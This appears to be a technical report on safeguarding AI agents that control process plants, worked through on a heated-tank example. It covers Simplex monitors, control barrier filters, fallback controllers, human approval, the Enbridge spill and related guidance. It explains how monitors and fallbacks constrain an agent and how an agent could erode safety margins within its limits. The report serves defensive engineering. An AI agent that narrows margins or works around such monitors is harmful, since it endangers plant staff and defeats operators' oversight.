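The time available depends on how far the plant is from a limit and how fast it can move towards it. The worst case for the tank is a steam valve that opens fully and stays open. Starting from a true 73 °C, the liquid reaches each limit after these times:

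| Limit | Normal flow | Flow stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Product spoils (80 °C) | 6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Safety system shuts off steam (95 °C) | 25 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Liquid boils (about 100 °C) | 34 minutes | 9 minutes |

A barrier has to detect the problem, decide and finish acting within that time. A shut-off valve that takes a minute to close is fast enough to prevent boiling in either case, but it might not save the product if the flow has stopped.

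An agent can shorten the time without breaking any limit. If it runs the tank half full to reduce stock, every figure in the table halves. Raising the setpoint also shortens the time, because the liquid starts closer to each limit. Reactions that release heat leave even less time, since they speed up as the temperature rises.

### One twin at many sites

A company with 20 similar plants might run the same twin and agent at all of them. Suppose a twin has a 5% chance each year of containing an error that causes a serious upset. With 20 independently built twins, an average of about one plant a year would have such an upset. With one shared twin, the average is the same, but the company might go 19 years without an upset and then have one at all 20 plants at once. It would then have too few engineers and spare parts to deal with them all, and customers couldn't switch to a sister plant.

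Running several copies and taking a majority vote doesn't protect against design errors, because every copy has the same ones (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that learned components often have such shared faults.

Copies can also overload a utility they share. If ten tanks on one steam main receive the same update and their setpoints rise in the same minute, their combined steam demand increases by almost 900 kW. The company can reduce this risk by updating one plant first, spacing out updates to the others and keeping the old version ready. But a few weeks between updates won't reveal an error that appears only in summer.

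### Limits on values and rates

The simplest barrier is a permitted range for each setpoint. If the control system rejects anything above 76 °C, the liquid reaches only 79 °C despite the thermometer's 3 °C error, and the product is undamaged. A cap of 78 °C would have let the liquid reach 81 °C and damaged the product. Engineers therefore have to subtract the likely sensor error and any overshoot from the real limit before they set the cap.

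A rate limit leaves more time to detect an error. If the setpoint can rise by only 1 °C an hour, the liquid takes seven hours to pass 80 °C instead of about six minutes, which is long enough for a laboratory sample to show that the thermometer is wrong. But the limit should apply mainly to increases, since cutting the temperature slowly could make an emergency worse. The plant also needs a cap on the total change, because 1 °C an hour adds up to 24 °C in a day.

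Separate limits on each input miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the agent controls the steam directly and may choose any flow from 0.3 to 0.6 kg/s and any heat from 60 to 130 kW. The lowest flow and the highest heat are both permitted, but together they would boil the liquid. A barrier can catch this combination only if it checks the state of the whole tank.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

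Sha and colleagues proposed such a barrier for industrial plants in 1995. They describe a factory where new setpoints had improved yield in a pilot plant, but the line manager wouldn't install them, partly because the last attempt to change the control software had stopped the whole process. Their design, called Simplex, lets a plant try new software while an older controller stands by. In a demonstration, they invited the audience to insert bugs into a program that was balancing an upright pendulum, and the safeguards kept the bugs from making control worse.

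Simplex has three parts: a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which of them runs the plant. In an agent's case, the switching condition is:

*The agent may act for the next interval only if, from every state the plant could reach in that interval, the simple controller can still keep it within its limits.*

The monitor only has to check whether the agent's command might lead to instability, not whether it is a good command. In Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the monitor always rejects a command that might lead to instability and allows any other. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its main flight software is complex, but its backup uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range that the backup can handle.

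On the tank, the simple controller could shut off the steam. If the monitor checks once a minute and the valve takes a minute to close, the liquid could get two more minutes of full heat. With the flow stopped, that heats it by 5.7 °C, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller at 74.3 °C to keep the liquid below 80 °C. The agent could never hold the tank at 75 °C. If the monitor checks every five seconds and the valve closes in ten, it can switch at 79.3 °C. A faster fallback therefore gives the agent a wider temperature range in which to earn a profit, although the monitor still needs an allowance for sensor error.

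Engineers have to work out the switching rule separately for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes. If the rule is too cautious, the monitor takes over unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduced this problem on a mobile robot by doing the heavy calculation in advance. The remaining check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The advance calculation would be harder for a chemical plant, because its equations are much more complex than the robot's equations of motion.

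The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. If the agent resumes as soon as the tank has cooled by a degree, it may push the temperature up again, and control will switch back and forth between the agent and the simple controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends waiting until the system has settled under the simple controller. On the tank, that could take about 100 minutes. A person should probably find out why the monitor switched before the agent resumes.

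### Control barriers

A control barrier function corrects the agent's command instead of replacing the agent. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. For the tank, h = 80 − T. The basic condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant α sets how quickly the plant may approach the limit. Combining the condition with the tank's energy balance gives the most heat the coil may deliver:

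Q ≤ F · c · (T − Tin) + α · M · c · (80 − T)

With α at 0.1 per minute, the cap falls as the tank warms:

| Temperature | Heat needed to hold it | Most heat allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 105 kW | 175 kW |
| 75 °C | 115.5 kW | 150.5 kW |
| 79 °C | 123.9 kW | 130.9 kW |
| 80 °C | 126 kW | 126 kW |

If the agent commands 200 kW at 75 °C, the filter reduces it to 150.5 kW, but it leaves a 120 kW command unchanged. *Safe-SDL* proposes the same kind of minimal correction for AI-run laboratories, and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, applies it to cars and walking robots.

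The guarantee depends on the model in the formula. Suppose the flow has fallen to 0.25 kg/s, but the filter still uses 0.5. If the agent keeps requesting maximum heat, the filter will let the tank settle at nearly 91 °C. With the correct flow but a thermometer that reads 3 °C low, the tank will settle at about 82 °C. In both cases, the filter's calculations satisfy the condition.

One remedy is to add a margin m to a step-by-step version of the condition:

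h(predicted next state) − m ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, plays the same role as α. The margin has to exceed the model's error, but Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* that this error is usually unknown. Their method starts with a large margin and shrinks it as evidence accumulates. In their worked example, 62 consecutive steps without an excessive error are enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that such errors happen at least one time in ten.

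The method was tested on simulated robots. It needs a starting margin that engineers already know is safe, and it could miss a constant error in the tank's thermometer.

Jäger and colleagues list other weaknesses. Near the limit, a filter may switch on and off rapidly and wear out valves, and sometimes no permitted command satisfies the condition. The heated tank avoids the second problem because incoming cold liquid always cools it. But if a reactor makes heat faster than its cooling system can remove it, no safe command is available.

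### The safety system and mechanical relief

The tank's safety instrumented system shuts off the steam at 95 °C through its own valve. IEC 61511 is the international standard for such systems in the process industries. Its main requirements date from 2016, were amended in 2017, and remain in the set of documents IEC (2026) issued in February. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, says that complying with the standard means considering the separation of the safety system's sensors, valves, logic and wiring from the control system's.

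Engineers measure a safety function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. The standard's safety integrity levels, or SILs, divide this into bands. A SIL 1 function fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times better, up to SIL 4. Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, give a simple formula:

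probability of failure on demand = failure rate × time between tests / 2

If the steam shut-off fails dangerously once in 50 years on average and the plant tests it every year, the result is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01. Testing it every two years would double the risk, because a hidden fault would go undetected for longer.

The last barrier is a spring-loaded relief valve, which has no software. If the tank is closed and the liquid boils, the valve opens when the pressure gets high enough. Foord and colleagues say that relief valves and bursting discs are usually credited with cutting risk by a factor of at least 100. But they work only under the conditions they were designed for. With the steam supplying 200 kW of heat, the tank's relief valve has to pass about 320 kg of vapour an hour. If the company later fits a bigger coil so that the agent can heat the tank faster, the old valve may be too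 small. The valve also releases hot vapour, which has to go somewhere safe.

### Counting the layers

Layers of protection analysis estimates the accident rate by multiplying how often upsets happen by the chance that each independent barrier fails. If ordinary control causes 0.1 dangerous upsets a year and the safety system fails on 1 demand in 100, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or one accident in 1,000 years. If an agent's errors raise the upsets to two a year, the expected rate with the same safety system rises to one accident in 50 years.

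Now suppose the safety system uses the same thermometer as the twin. A reading 3 °C low would only delay the shut-off until the liquid reached 98 °C, but a reading stuck at 70 °C would prevent it. With a setpoint of 75 °C, the controller would keep the steam fully on, and the liquid would boil after about 36 minutes. The safety system's factor of 100 doesn't apply to any upset that starts with a stuck reading.

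| Dangerous upsets a year | Upsets the shared sensor hides | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 2 | None | 1 in 50 years |
| 0.1 | All | 1 in 10 years |
| 2 | 0.1 a year | About 1 in 8 years |

In the last row, the shared thermometer causes only one upset in 20 but most of the accidents. A working relief valve would cut the rates by another factor of 100, because it responds to pressure and doesn't use the thermometer.

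Two upsets a year also change the calculation. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a safety function as "low demand" only if it has to act at most once a year. Above that, engineers rate it by how often it fails rather than by its chance of failing on each demand. Foord and colleagues advise testing at least twice as often as demands occur, and preferably five times as often. For two upsets a year, that means a test every three months or, preferably, every five weeks. Many plants can't test more often than every three to six months.

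Even where the plant can absorb the extra upsets, it may need a more reliable safety trip to handle them. In *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, Beedle (2020) works through the example of a vessel that might overfill and burst. Failures of the level controller contribute 0.1 upsets a year and operators' start-up mistakes contribute 0.2. To meet a target of one fatal accident in a million years, the vessel needs a SIL 2 trip that fails at most once in 120 demands. If an agent took over the level and raised the 0.1 to 2, the vessel would need a SIL 3 trip that fails at most once in about 2,000 demands. Foord and colleagues found that, of the 300 safety functions on a typical offshore gas platform, 18 were at SIL 1, one was at SIL 2 and none were at SIL 3. They see a need for SIL 3 as a reason to reconsider the plant's design.

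These are conventional figures, and Beedle thinks they are often too pessimistic. At 0.1 failures a year each, a site with 200 control loops would have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks, which doesn't match experience. But agents lack the decades of operating experience that control loops have. The agent at ENEOS has run for about four years without a reported problem caused by the model. Even if it had no dangerous upsets in that time, this shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.75 a year. Showing a rate below 0.1 would take 30 years without a dangerous upset.

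Several of the safeguards around an agent can't count as protection layers when they depend on the thing that failed. According to AIChE, the ordinary control system counts as a layer only if it had no part in starting the upset. By the same reasoning, a pre-execution check isn't a layer of protection against an error in the twin it runs on, and a setpoint limit isn't one against a fault in a sensor it relies on.

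ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) assigns Usage Level C to AI that isn't part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. Level D is for AI that engineers have separated and constrained so well that it has no effect on the safety function. An agent that sets the tank's temperature would normally belong in Level C, and a company that claims Level D should have to show why the agent's errors can't cause more trips. A good agent could also reduce trips by keeping the plant steadier than operators do. ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed specification, TS 22440, which will include guidance on conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to its *New Work Item Proposal*.

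### What the barriers miss

At 81 °C, the tank could spoil more than 14 tonnes of product in an eight-hour shift without setting off any safety barrier. Damage to equipment can also build up without any single reading looking dangerous. An agent that moves a steam valve every few seconds may wear it out in months, and a few extra degrees can speed up corrosion.

Emissions can also rise while every temperature and pressure stays in range, for instance if warmer liquid gives off more solvent vapour than the plant's filters can capture. Foord and colleagues say engineers can apply the same methods to environmental and financial risks. On the tank, that might mean adding a separate thermometer at the outlet that triggers a valve to send liquid hotter than 79 °C to a holding tank. The company has to decide that the product is worth the cost of this safeguard.

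The hardest hazard to protect against is one that nobody listed. Layers of protection analysis starts from a list of hazards that engineers draw up by asking what could go wrong in each part of the plant, and they tend to think about the ways people run it. An agent may find a profitable combination of low flow, high temperature and a nearly empty tank that no operator would have tried. If that combination makes the liquid foam into a vent pipe, there may be no sensor to detect the foam and no trip to stop it. The best protection is to keep the agent within the conditions the hazard study covered, and any wider range should require a new study.

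### When the fallback is unsafe

Switching the agent off doesn't by itself make a plant safe. Shutting off steam is a passive measure that needs little to work, but emergency cooling is an active one that needs pumps, water and electricity. HSE warns that active measures are especially vulnerable when a shared utility fails. If the agent's error has already overloaded the cooling water, emergency cooling may fail when the plant needs it.

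The right action also changes with the stage of operation. Suppose the full reaction in a reactor would warm the mixture by 60 °C. In steady running, only 5% of the material is waiting to react, so a sudden reaction would add 3 °C. During a cold start-up, the reaction is slow and half the material may still be unreacted. Returning the reactor to its usual 70 °C as a fallback would be harmless an hour later, but at this stage it could set off the stored reaction and, if the cooling can't keep up, take the mixture to about 100 °C.

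The usual protections are also weakest during start-up. In Beedle's example, the operator runs the level controller by hand and stands near the vessel, so a mistake is more likely and more dangerous. If the fallback is to switch the plant to a conventional controller, that controller may not be on.

Jäger and colleagues partly address this by using several backup controllers and a monitor that chooses the one suited to current conditions. A plant could have one backup for heating up, another for steady running and a third for shutting down. Each backup needs its own tested switching rule.

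Fallbacks also become less reliable if nobody uses them. A backup loop that fails unnoticed at a rate of 0.1 a year has about a 10% chance of not working after a year idle. Beedle calculates that using the loop every six weeks cuts that chance to about 1%, because a fault then shows up while the plant is safe. A company could schedule regular periods without the agent to exercise the fallback, and keep the agent disconnected during start-up until the plant reaches conditions where the fallback has already worked.

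## What human operators can catch

When a safeguard stops an agent, a person usually has to decide what happens next, and companies often count on that person to notice errors that no safeguard covers. Operators can do this if they have time to check, information that doesn't come from the twin, and the authority to act. Even then, people often follow a computer's wrong advice, as they did 17% and 57% of the time in two of the experiments described below.

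### Four roles

A person can carry out a change the agent proposes, approve it, veto it, or supervise the agent as a whole. These roles differ most in what happens when the person is busy elsewhere.

| Role | If the operator does nothing | What the operator might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Making the change | The plant stays as it is | A value that looks wrong for today's conditions |
| Approving the change | The plant stays as it is | The same, if the operator really checks |
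| Vetoing the change | The change goes ahead | An obvious error, if the operator is looking |
| Supervising the agent | The agent carries on | A pattern over hours or days |

When operators type in a new setpoint themselves, as they did during the advisory months at ENEOS, they have to read the number, and they stay in practice. Approving an agent's change takes only a click, which is easy to do without thinking. In one study, pilots said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected the idea of reviewing every recommendation (*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, 2025).

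Under a veto, a change goes ahead unless the operator objects. If the operator has two minutes to object to a change to the heated tank and spends them on an alarm elsewhere, they have in effect approved it. A supervisor, who can narrow the agent's limits or switch it off, will probably miss a single bad setpoint but may notice that the agent has raised the temperature on six of the past seven days.

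Operators can have the authority to stop an agent and still hesitate to use it. Operators at ENEOS were free to switch the agent off, yet some phoned to ask whether they could. An operator who stops an agent may have to explain the lost production, even if the stop prevented an accident that nobody will ever know about.

### How long an approval takes

If an agent proposes one change every five minutes on each of eight units, the operator has 96 proposals an hour to review. That allows 37.5 seconds for each if the operator has no other duties, and less than 19 seconds if alarms and phone calls take up half the hour.

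At 96 proposals an hour, an operator has 37.5 seconds to review each one. That is enough time to see that 90 °C is an unusual temperature for the tank. But comparing two thermometers, looking at the past hour's steam use and finding out whether the flow is about to change might take three minutes. At that pace the operator can check 20 proposals an hour, and the other 76 either wait or go through unchecked.

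The operator may also return to a unit too late to correct a mistake. An operator who checks the eight units in turn sees the tank every five minutes. If the steam valve sticks fully open when the liquid is at 73 °C, the product spoils in about six minutes, which leaves one minute to spare. If the flow has stopped as well, the product spoils after 2.5 minutes, halfway through the operator's round. An alarm could bring the operator back sooner if the thermometer is accurate.

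Operators also have difficulty judging an agent's changes when the process is slow. The tank takes about 100 minutes to settle, so the agent would make about 20 more changes before the first had taken full effect. An operator watching the temperature couldn't tell which changes had helped.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to propose fewer changes. If it proposed one an hour on each unit, the operator would have 7.5 minutes for each approval. Or the agent could act freely within a narrow range, behind automatic barriers, and ask for approval only when a change is unusual or hard to undo, such as draining a vessel. If 5 of the 96 proposals needed approval, the operator would have 12 minutes for each. Ordinary software should decide which changes qualify, since an agent that misunderstands the plant may not recognise an unusual change. The software should also count several small steps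 as one large change.

### Seeing more than the twin

More time doesn't help an operator whose only view of the plant is the twin. If the tank's thermometer reads 3 °C low, the temperature trend on the control-room screen has the same error as the twin, so an operator could compare the two for an hour and find no difference.

A second thermometer helps the operator only if the screen shows both readings, not just the twin's combined estimate. A laboratory sample with too much by-product would also expose the error, as would a colleague's reading from a portable thermometer.

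Operators can also compare the twin's predicted response with the plant's actual response. Suppose the agent raises the setpoint from 70 to 75 °C, and the screen plots the predicted temperature beside the measured one. If scale on the heating coil limits heat transfer, the measured line flattens near 72 °C while the prediction continues to 75 °C. The screen has to keep the prediction made when the setpoint changed. If the twin updates its prediction after every reading, the two lines will stay close together and hide the problem.

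This display wouldn't reveal the bad thermometer, though. A thermometer that always reads 3 °C low still shows a 5 °C rise when the liquid warms by 5 °C, and the extra heat needed is the same 10.5 kW. So the operator needs both the response plot and the independent instrument.

### The Enbridge pipeline rupture

In July 2010, staff at the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge restarted a broken oil pipeline twice, even though they had hours to think, several signs of trouble and the authority to stop pumping. No AI agent was involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the staff's decisions almost minute by minute in its accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

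Enbridge ran the pipeline, Line 6B, from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. One of its leak detectors worked much like a digital twin. It took live pressures, flows and temperatures from the control system, calculated how much oil should be moving through each section and raised an alarm if the flow meters showed a different amount. A specialist analyst then interpreted the alarm for the operators.

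The line burst near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Several alarms appeared within five minutes, including a severe one from the leak detector. The analyst blamed column separation, a pocket of vapour in the line that can produce similar readings. Then the leak alarm cleared, and the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure. But these alarms always cleared after a shutdown, because the oil stops flowing. The specialists knew this, but neither the control room's written procedures nor the analysts' mentioned it.

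The operator on the next shift said nobody had told him about the alarms. He started the line at 4:04 a.m., and a leak alarm appeared within eight minutes. A different analyst again blamed column separation, then realised that the model was wrong about a pumping station whose valves were closed. This real plant–model mismatch made the detector's alarms less believable.

The simpler evidence pointed to a leak. The pressure leaving the Marshall pumping station had been 486 pounds per square inch just before the rupture, and now it never rose above 3. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after almost an hour of pumping only 71,062 gallons had reached the far end. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely. The operator said that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

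In 1991, Enbridge staff mistook a rupture for column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut down a line if they couldn't explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. During another rupture in 2010, a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed more time, and pumping went on for about an hour. The analyst later called the alarm false, a supervisor agreed to try again, and the operator pumped for another half-hour.

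On the third shift, an operator looked back through the records, found the sudden pressure drop and reported it. A regional manager still doubted that the line had burst, because nobody had phoned Enbridge about a spill. Local residents had been calling emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening. At 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas company worker called the control room to report oil in a creek.

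The two restarts added about 683,000 gallons, or 81% of the spill. Stopping for good after ten minutes would have limited that to about 66,000 gallons, even at the full 396,000 gallons an hour.

According to the NTSB, the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, although his job was only to assess the alarm. The staff gave his interpretation more weight than reliable signs such as the lack of pressure. His explanation, column separation, was natural because it was common at start-up and few of the operators had seen a rupture. But the records showed that such alarms were rare on Line 6B, and none of the earlier ones had come from near Marshall.

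An AI agent could easily end up in the analyst's position. If it blames a faulty sensor for a gap between the twin and the plant, it will often be right, and operators will get used to accepting that explanation. Enbridge's procedures didn't require staff to rule out a leak before accepting a harmless cause. A plant that uses an agent could require its staff to do so, and have someone other than the agent collect the evidence.

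### Experiments with AI advice

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first had ordinary alarms, the second had a system that filtered out minor alarms, and the third had that system plus on-screen procedures. The fourth also had an AI system that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and listed the steps to recover.

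In two simpler scenarios, the group with AI advice reacted faster and recovered sooner than the group with on-screen procedures alone. The hardest scenario combined a cooling fault with a flood of alarms, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating. The AI group acknowledged more alarms in this scenario, but its outcomes weren't significantly better. Filtering out minor alarms, a much simpler aid, reduced errors. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the AI.

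Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used the same simulator with 47 participants and reported that AI support lowered perceived workload and improved situational awareness. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, and neither experiment tested what operators do when the advice is wrong.

Studies outside control rooms did test this, although their tasks were quite different:

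- In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people received automated advice on manoeuvres. They followed correct advice 75.3% of the time and wrong advice 56.6% of the time. Making the system more transparent didn't significantly change how often they followed wrong advice.
- In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. Only 25 of 150 accepted a wrong AI assessment.
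- *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.
- Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports on 450 nursing students and 12 nurses who monitored patients remotely. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, but it collapsed when the predictions were most wrong, even if the screen also showed data that didn't support them.

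The first ten suggestions shown to the radiologists were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. A long advisory period with a good agent could build the same trust among operators. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* reports that reliance on wrong advice grew with repeated use, even when people used the AI only briefly each time. Research cited in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) links excessive reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. Operators might therefore be less likely to question a difficult change if a language-model agent writes a long justification for it.

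*Beyond AI advice* (2026) has a formula that helps to show what an approver adds:

accuracy = H · A + H · (1 − A) · (1 − w) + (1 − H) · A · r

H is the share of decisions the operator would get right alone, and A is the share the agent would get right alone. The operator accepts the agent's advice with probability r when only the agent is right, and with probability w when only the operator is right.

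Take an operator who is right 80% of the time and an agent that is right 90% of the time. With r at 75% and w at 57%, roughly the rates in the manoeuvring study, the pair is right 89% of the time. That is slightly worse than the agent alone. If w falls to 17%, as in the legal experiment, the pair reaches 92%. (Both experiments measured how often people followed advice overall, not only when they would have disagreed with it, so the figures are illustrations.)

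The same source describes adding a second person who settles disagreements by judging independently. If that person is also right 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 93%. A faulty thermometer could still mislead both people.

### Better approval screens

Asking operators for their own judgement before they see the agent's proposal can help keep that judgement independent. The legal experiment compared this order with the usual one, on the theory that people who have already made a judgement are less likely to anchor on the AI's. An operator couldn't do this 96 times an hour, but could do it for five unusual changes. The screen might show the tank's raw readings, have the operator enter a suitable temperature, and then show the agent's proposal of 78 °C.

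Showing operators the twin's uncertainty also helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on an AI more appropriately when they could see its confidence, though they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. On the tank, an operator who saw a predicted peak of "78.5 °C, give or take 3" would know that the product might spoil. If the twin has never run near 78 °C, the stated range may itself be wrong, so the screen should also show whether the plant has operated near that temperature.

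Abbas and colleagues' system showed participants an exact control value from a reinforcement-learning agent only if the value fell within a range calculated by a separate model based on expert knowledge. Otherwise, participants saw the procedure and the range. This avoids giving a precise number when the models disagree, but the system would be even more useful if it also showed operators that the models disagreed.

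Companies can measure whether human approval catches an agent's mistakes. Reliance is excessive, by one definition in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, when people accept advice more often than it is correct. If operators approve 99% of proposals from an agent that is right 95% of the time, they approve at least four wrong proposals in every hundred. A company could also insert deliberately wrong proposals, with software that stops them from reaching the plant, and count how many the operators reject.

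### Losing practice

Operators who take over from an agent need to be able to run the plant by hand. Before the agent took over, operators at ENEOS adjusted the valves about 48 times in a 12-hour shift. Someone who joined later might never have done this for a whole shift. Amazu and colleagues warn that automation can leave operators out of the loop for long periods, but that they suddenly become critical when it fails.

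Their scenarios were too short to measure how skills fade over years. Companies seem to take the problem seriously. Enbridge, for example, required an operator with 29 years' experience to requalify under a mentor after six months' leave. An operator who has watched an agent for six months has kept up with the plant's condition, but may have had almost as little practice controlling it as one who was on leave.

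Training has to include the failures that operators are expected to catch. Enbridge's operators practised leak scenarios each year, but on simulators that didn't produce the leak detector's alarms. Operators, analysts and shift leads also trained separately, so they never rehearsed what to do when one of them was wrong. A plant could use its twin as a training simulator, but instructors would have to add faults that the twin doesn't normally show, such as a thermometer that reads 3 °C low.

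Regular manual running tests the conventional controls and keeps operators' skills up. One 12-hour shift a month is less than 2% of the plant's running time, so it would lose little of the agent's saving. But if five crews took turns, each would get a manual shift only once every five months.

### Operators make mistakes too

An agent can make mistakes and still do better than a tired operator. Human staff misread the Enbridge alarms, and a simple program that enforced the ten-minute limit would have prevented most of the spill. In Beedle's example of a vessel that might overfill, operators' start-up mistakes cause twice as many dangerous upsets as failures of the level controller.

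Agents can also give operators more time to think. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students used a decision-support system for nuclear plants and made 25% fewer errors in 25% less time. Operators who no longer adjust valves by hand can use the time to look at long-term trends or walk around the plant.

That benefit disappears if the company gives each operator more units to watch. With 16 units instead of 8, the same rate of proposals per unit leaves less than 19 seconds for each approval, even if the operator has no other duties. Where an agent has a good record in a narrow range, it is probably safer to let it act there and save the operator's attention for unusual changes than to ask for 96 approvals an hour.

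Operators can also notice things that no instrument measures, such as a new noise from a pump or a strange smell. At Marshall, residents smelled the oil before anyone else noticed it, but the control room operators were in another country and didn't ask anyone nearby to check.

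## Rules, standards and responsibility

Most rules and guidance for AI agents in plants limit what an agent may do but give companies little help deciding how closely the agent's digital twin must match the plant. The EU's strictest duties for AI won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they often won't cover an agent that only optimises production. For now, process-safety law may offer more practical protection through an older requirement that companies review changes before making them.

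### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary for companies.

The agencies' firmest conclusion is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they aren't reliable enough. On the heated tank, a company following this advice wouldn't let a language model decide whether to bypass the steam shut-off at 95 °C. A setpoint of 78 °C is harder to classify, because the company might call it a production decision, but the setpoint also leaves the safeguards less time to act.

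The agencies advise companies to limit an AI system's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. They don't rule out such control, so a closed-loop agent like the one at ENEOS could be consistent with the guidance. They also suggest that companies first ask whether an established technology would do the job.

The agencies prefer that the plant push measurements out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no standing access to the plant network. This works well for an advisory agent, but a closed-loop agent outside the network needs a way to send setpoints back in. This is one reason to run a closed-loop agent inside the control system.

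The agencies also want companies to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, but they leave the numbers to each plant. The tank's engineers might choose three:

- the two thermometers differ by more than 1 °C
- the measured temperature differs from the twin's prediction by more than 2 °C for ten minutes
- the twin's latest reading is more than a minute old

The first would catch a thermometer that reads 3 °C low. The second might not, because the twin can learn the same error.

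The guidance recommends testing an AI system in stages, from simple simulations to realistic set-ups that include real hardware, before further tests in production. It contains little on how to show that the simulation represents the plant, so an agent could pass every stage with a twin that leaves out a side reaction. Companies therefore need to combine the guidance with a credibility standard for models, such as ASME V&V 40.

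### The Digital Twin Consortium's ten laws

*The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026) sets out more detailed demands. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group with over 200 members, published it in February 2026. The manifesto's ten "laws" have no legal force, and it carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own. The lead author, Pieter van Schalkwyk, heads XMPro, which sells software for industrial agents.

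| Law | Main demand | Can a buyer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Determinism | The same plant state always leads to the same approved action | Yes, by replaying saved states |
| 2. Physics | The agent respects equipment limits and the conservation of mass and energy | Partly, by submitting impossible actions |
| 3. Rules first | Written rules overrule the learned model | Partly, since tests can't show that the rules are complete |
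| 4. Separation | The agent can't send commands straight to equipment | Yes, by trying to |
| 5. Stop and fallback | People can override the agent, and simpler control takes over if it fails | Yes, by switching parts off |
| 6. Interoperability | The agent works with existing plant systems through a shared model | Yes, by measuring delays and errors |
| 7. Audit | Records show what the agent did and why | Partly, since a stated reason may not be the real one |
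| 8. Gradual autonomy | The agent gains authority in stages | Yes, by checking its permissions |
| 9. Several agents | Safety wins when agents disagree | Partly, by staging conflicts |
| 10. Controlled learning | Learned changes reach the plant only after approval | Yes, by checking versions and reversing an update |

One test requires safety-critical functions to switch to a backup in under five seconds, which is fast enough for the tank but too slow for many machines. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley leave conventional safety systems to handle emergencies that need a reaction within a second.

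One of the weaker criteria is that the agent has to run by itself for at least 15 days without a break before full use. That is less than half as long as the first ENEOS trial. At one change an hour, the agent would make only 360 changes in 15 days, so even a trial without a failure couldn't rule out a rate of one failure every five days.

The targets are for operators to accept over 60% of recommendations during the advisory stage and for people to intervene less than 5% of the time in closed loop. Operators who approve everything without reviewing it would meet both targets.

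The document is also inconsistent in places. Under Law 6, agents aren't supposed to use industrial communication protocols directly, but the highest of its three levels of integration has those protocols built into the agent's software.

Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley overstate their case when they promise safety that is "structurally guaranteed, not probabilistically predicted". If a tank's thermometer reads 3 °C low, a rule that blocks any temperature above 80 °C will let the tank reach 83 °C, and will do so every time, as Law 1 requires.

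Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* lists ten laws, but none sets a standard for the twin's fidelity. The agent queries the twin, which then validates the agent's decision, so both steps can fail together if the twin is wrong about the plant. The laws are a useful checklist for buying software, but buyers also need to ask for evidence of the twin's fidelity.

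### What EU law covers, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

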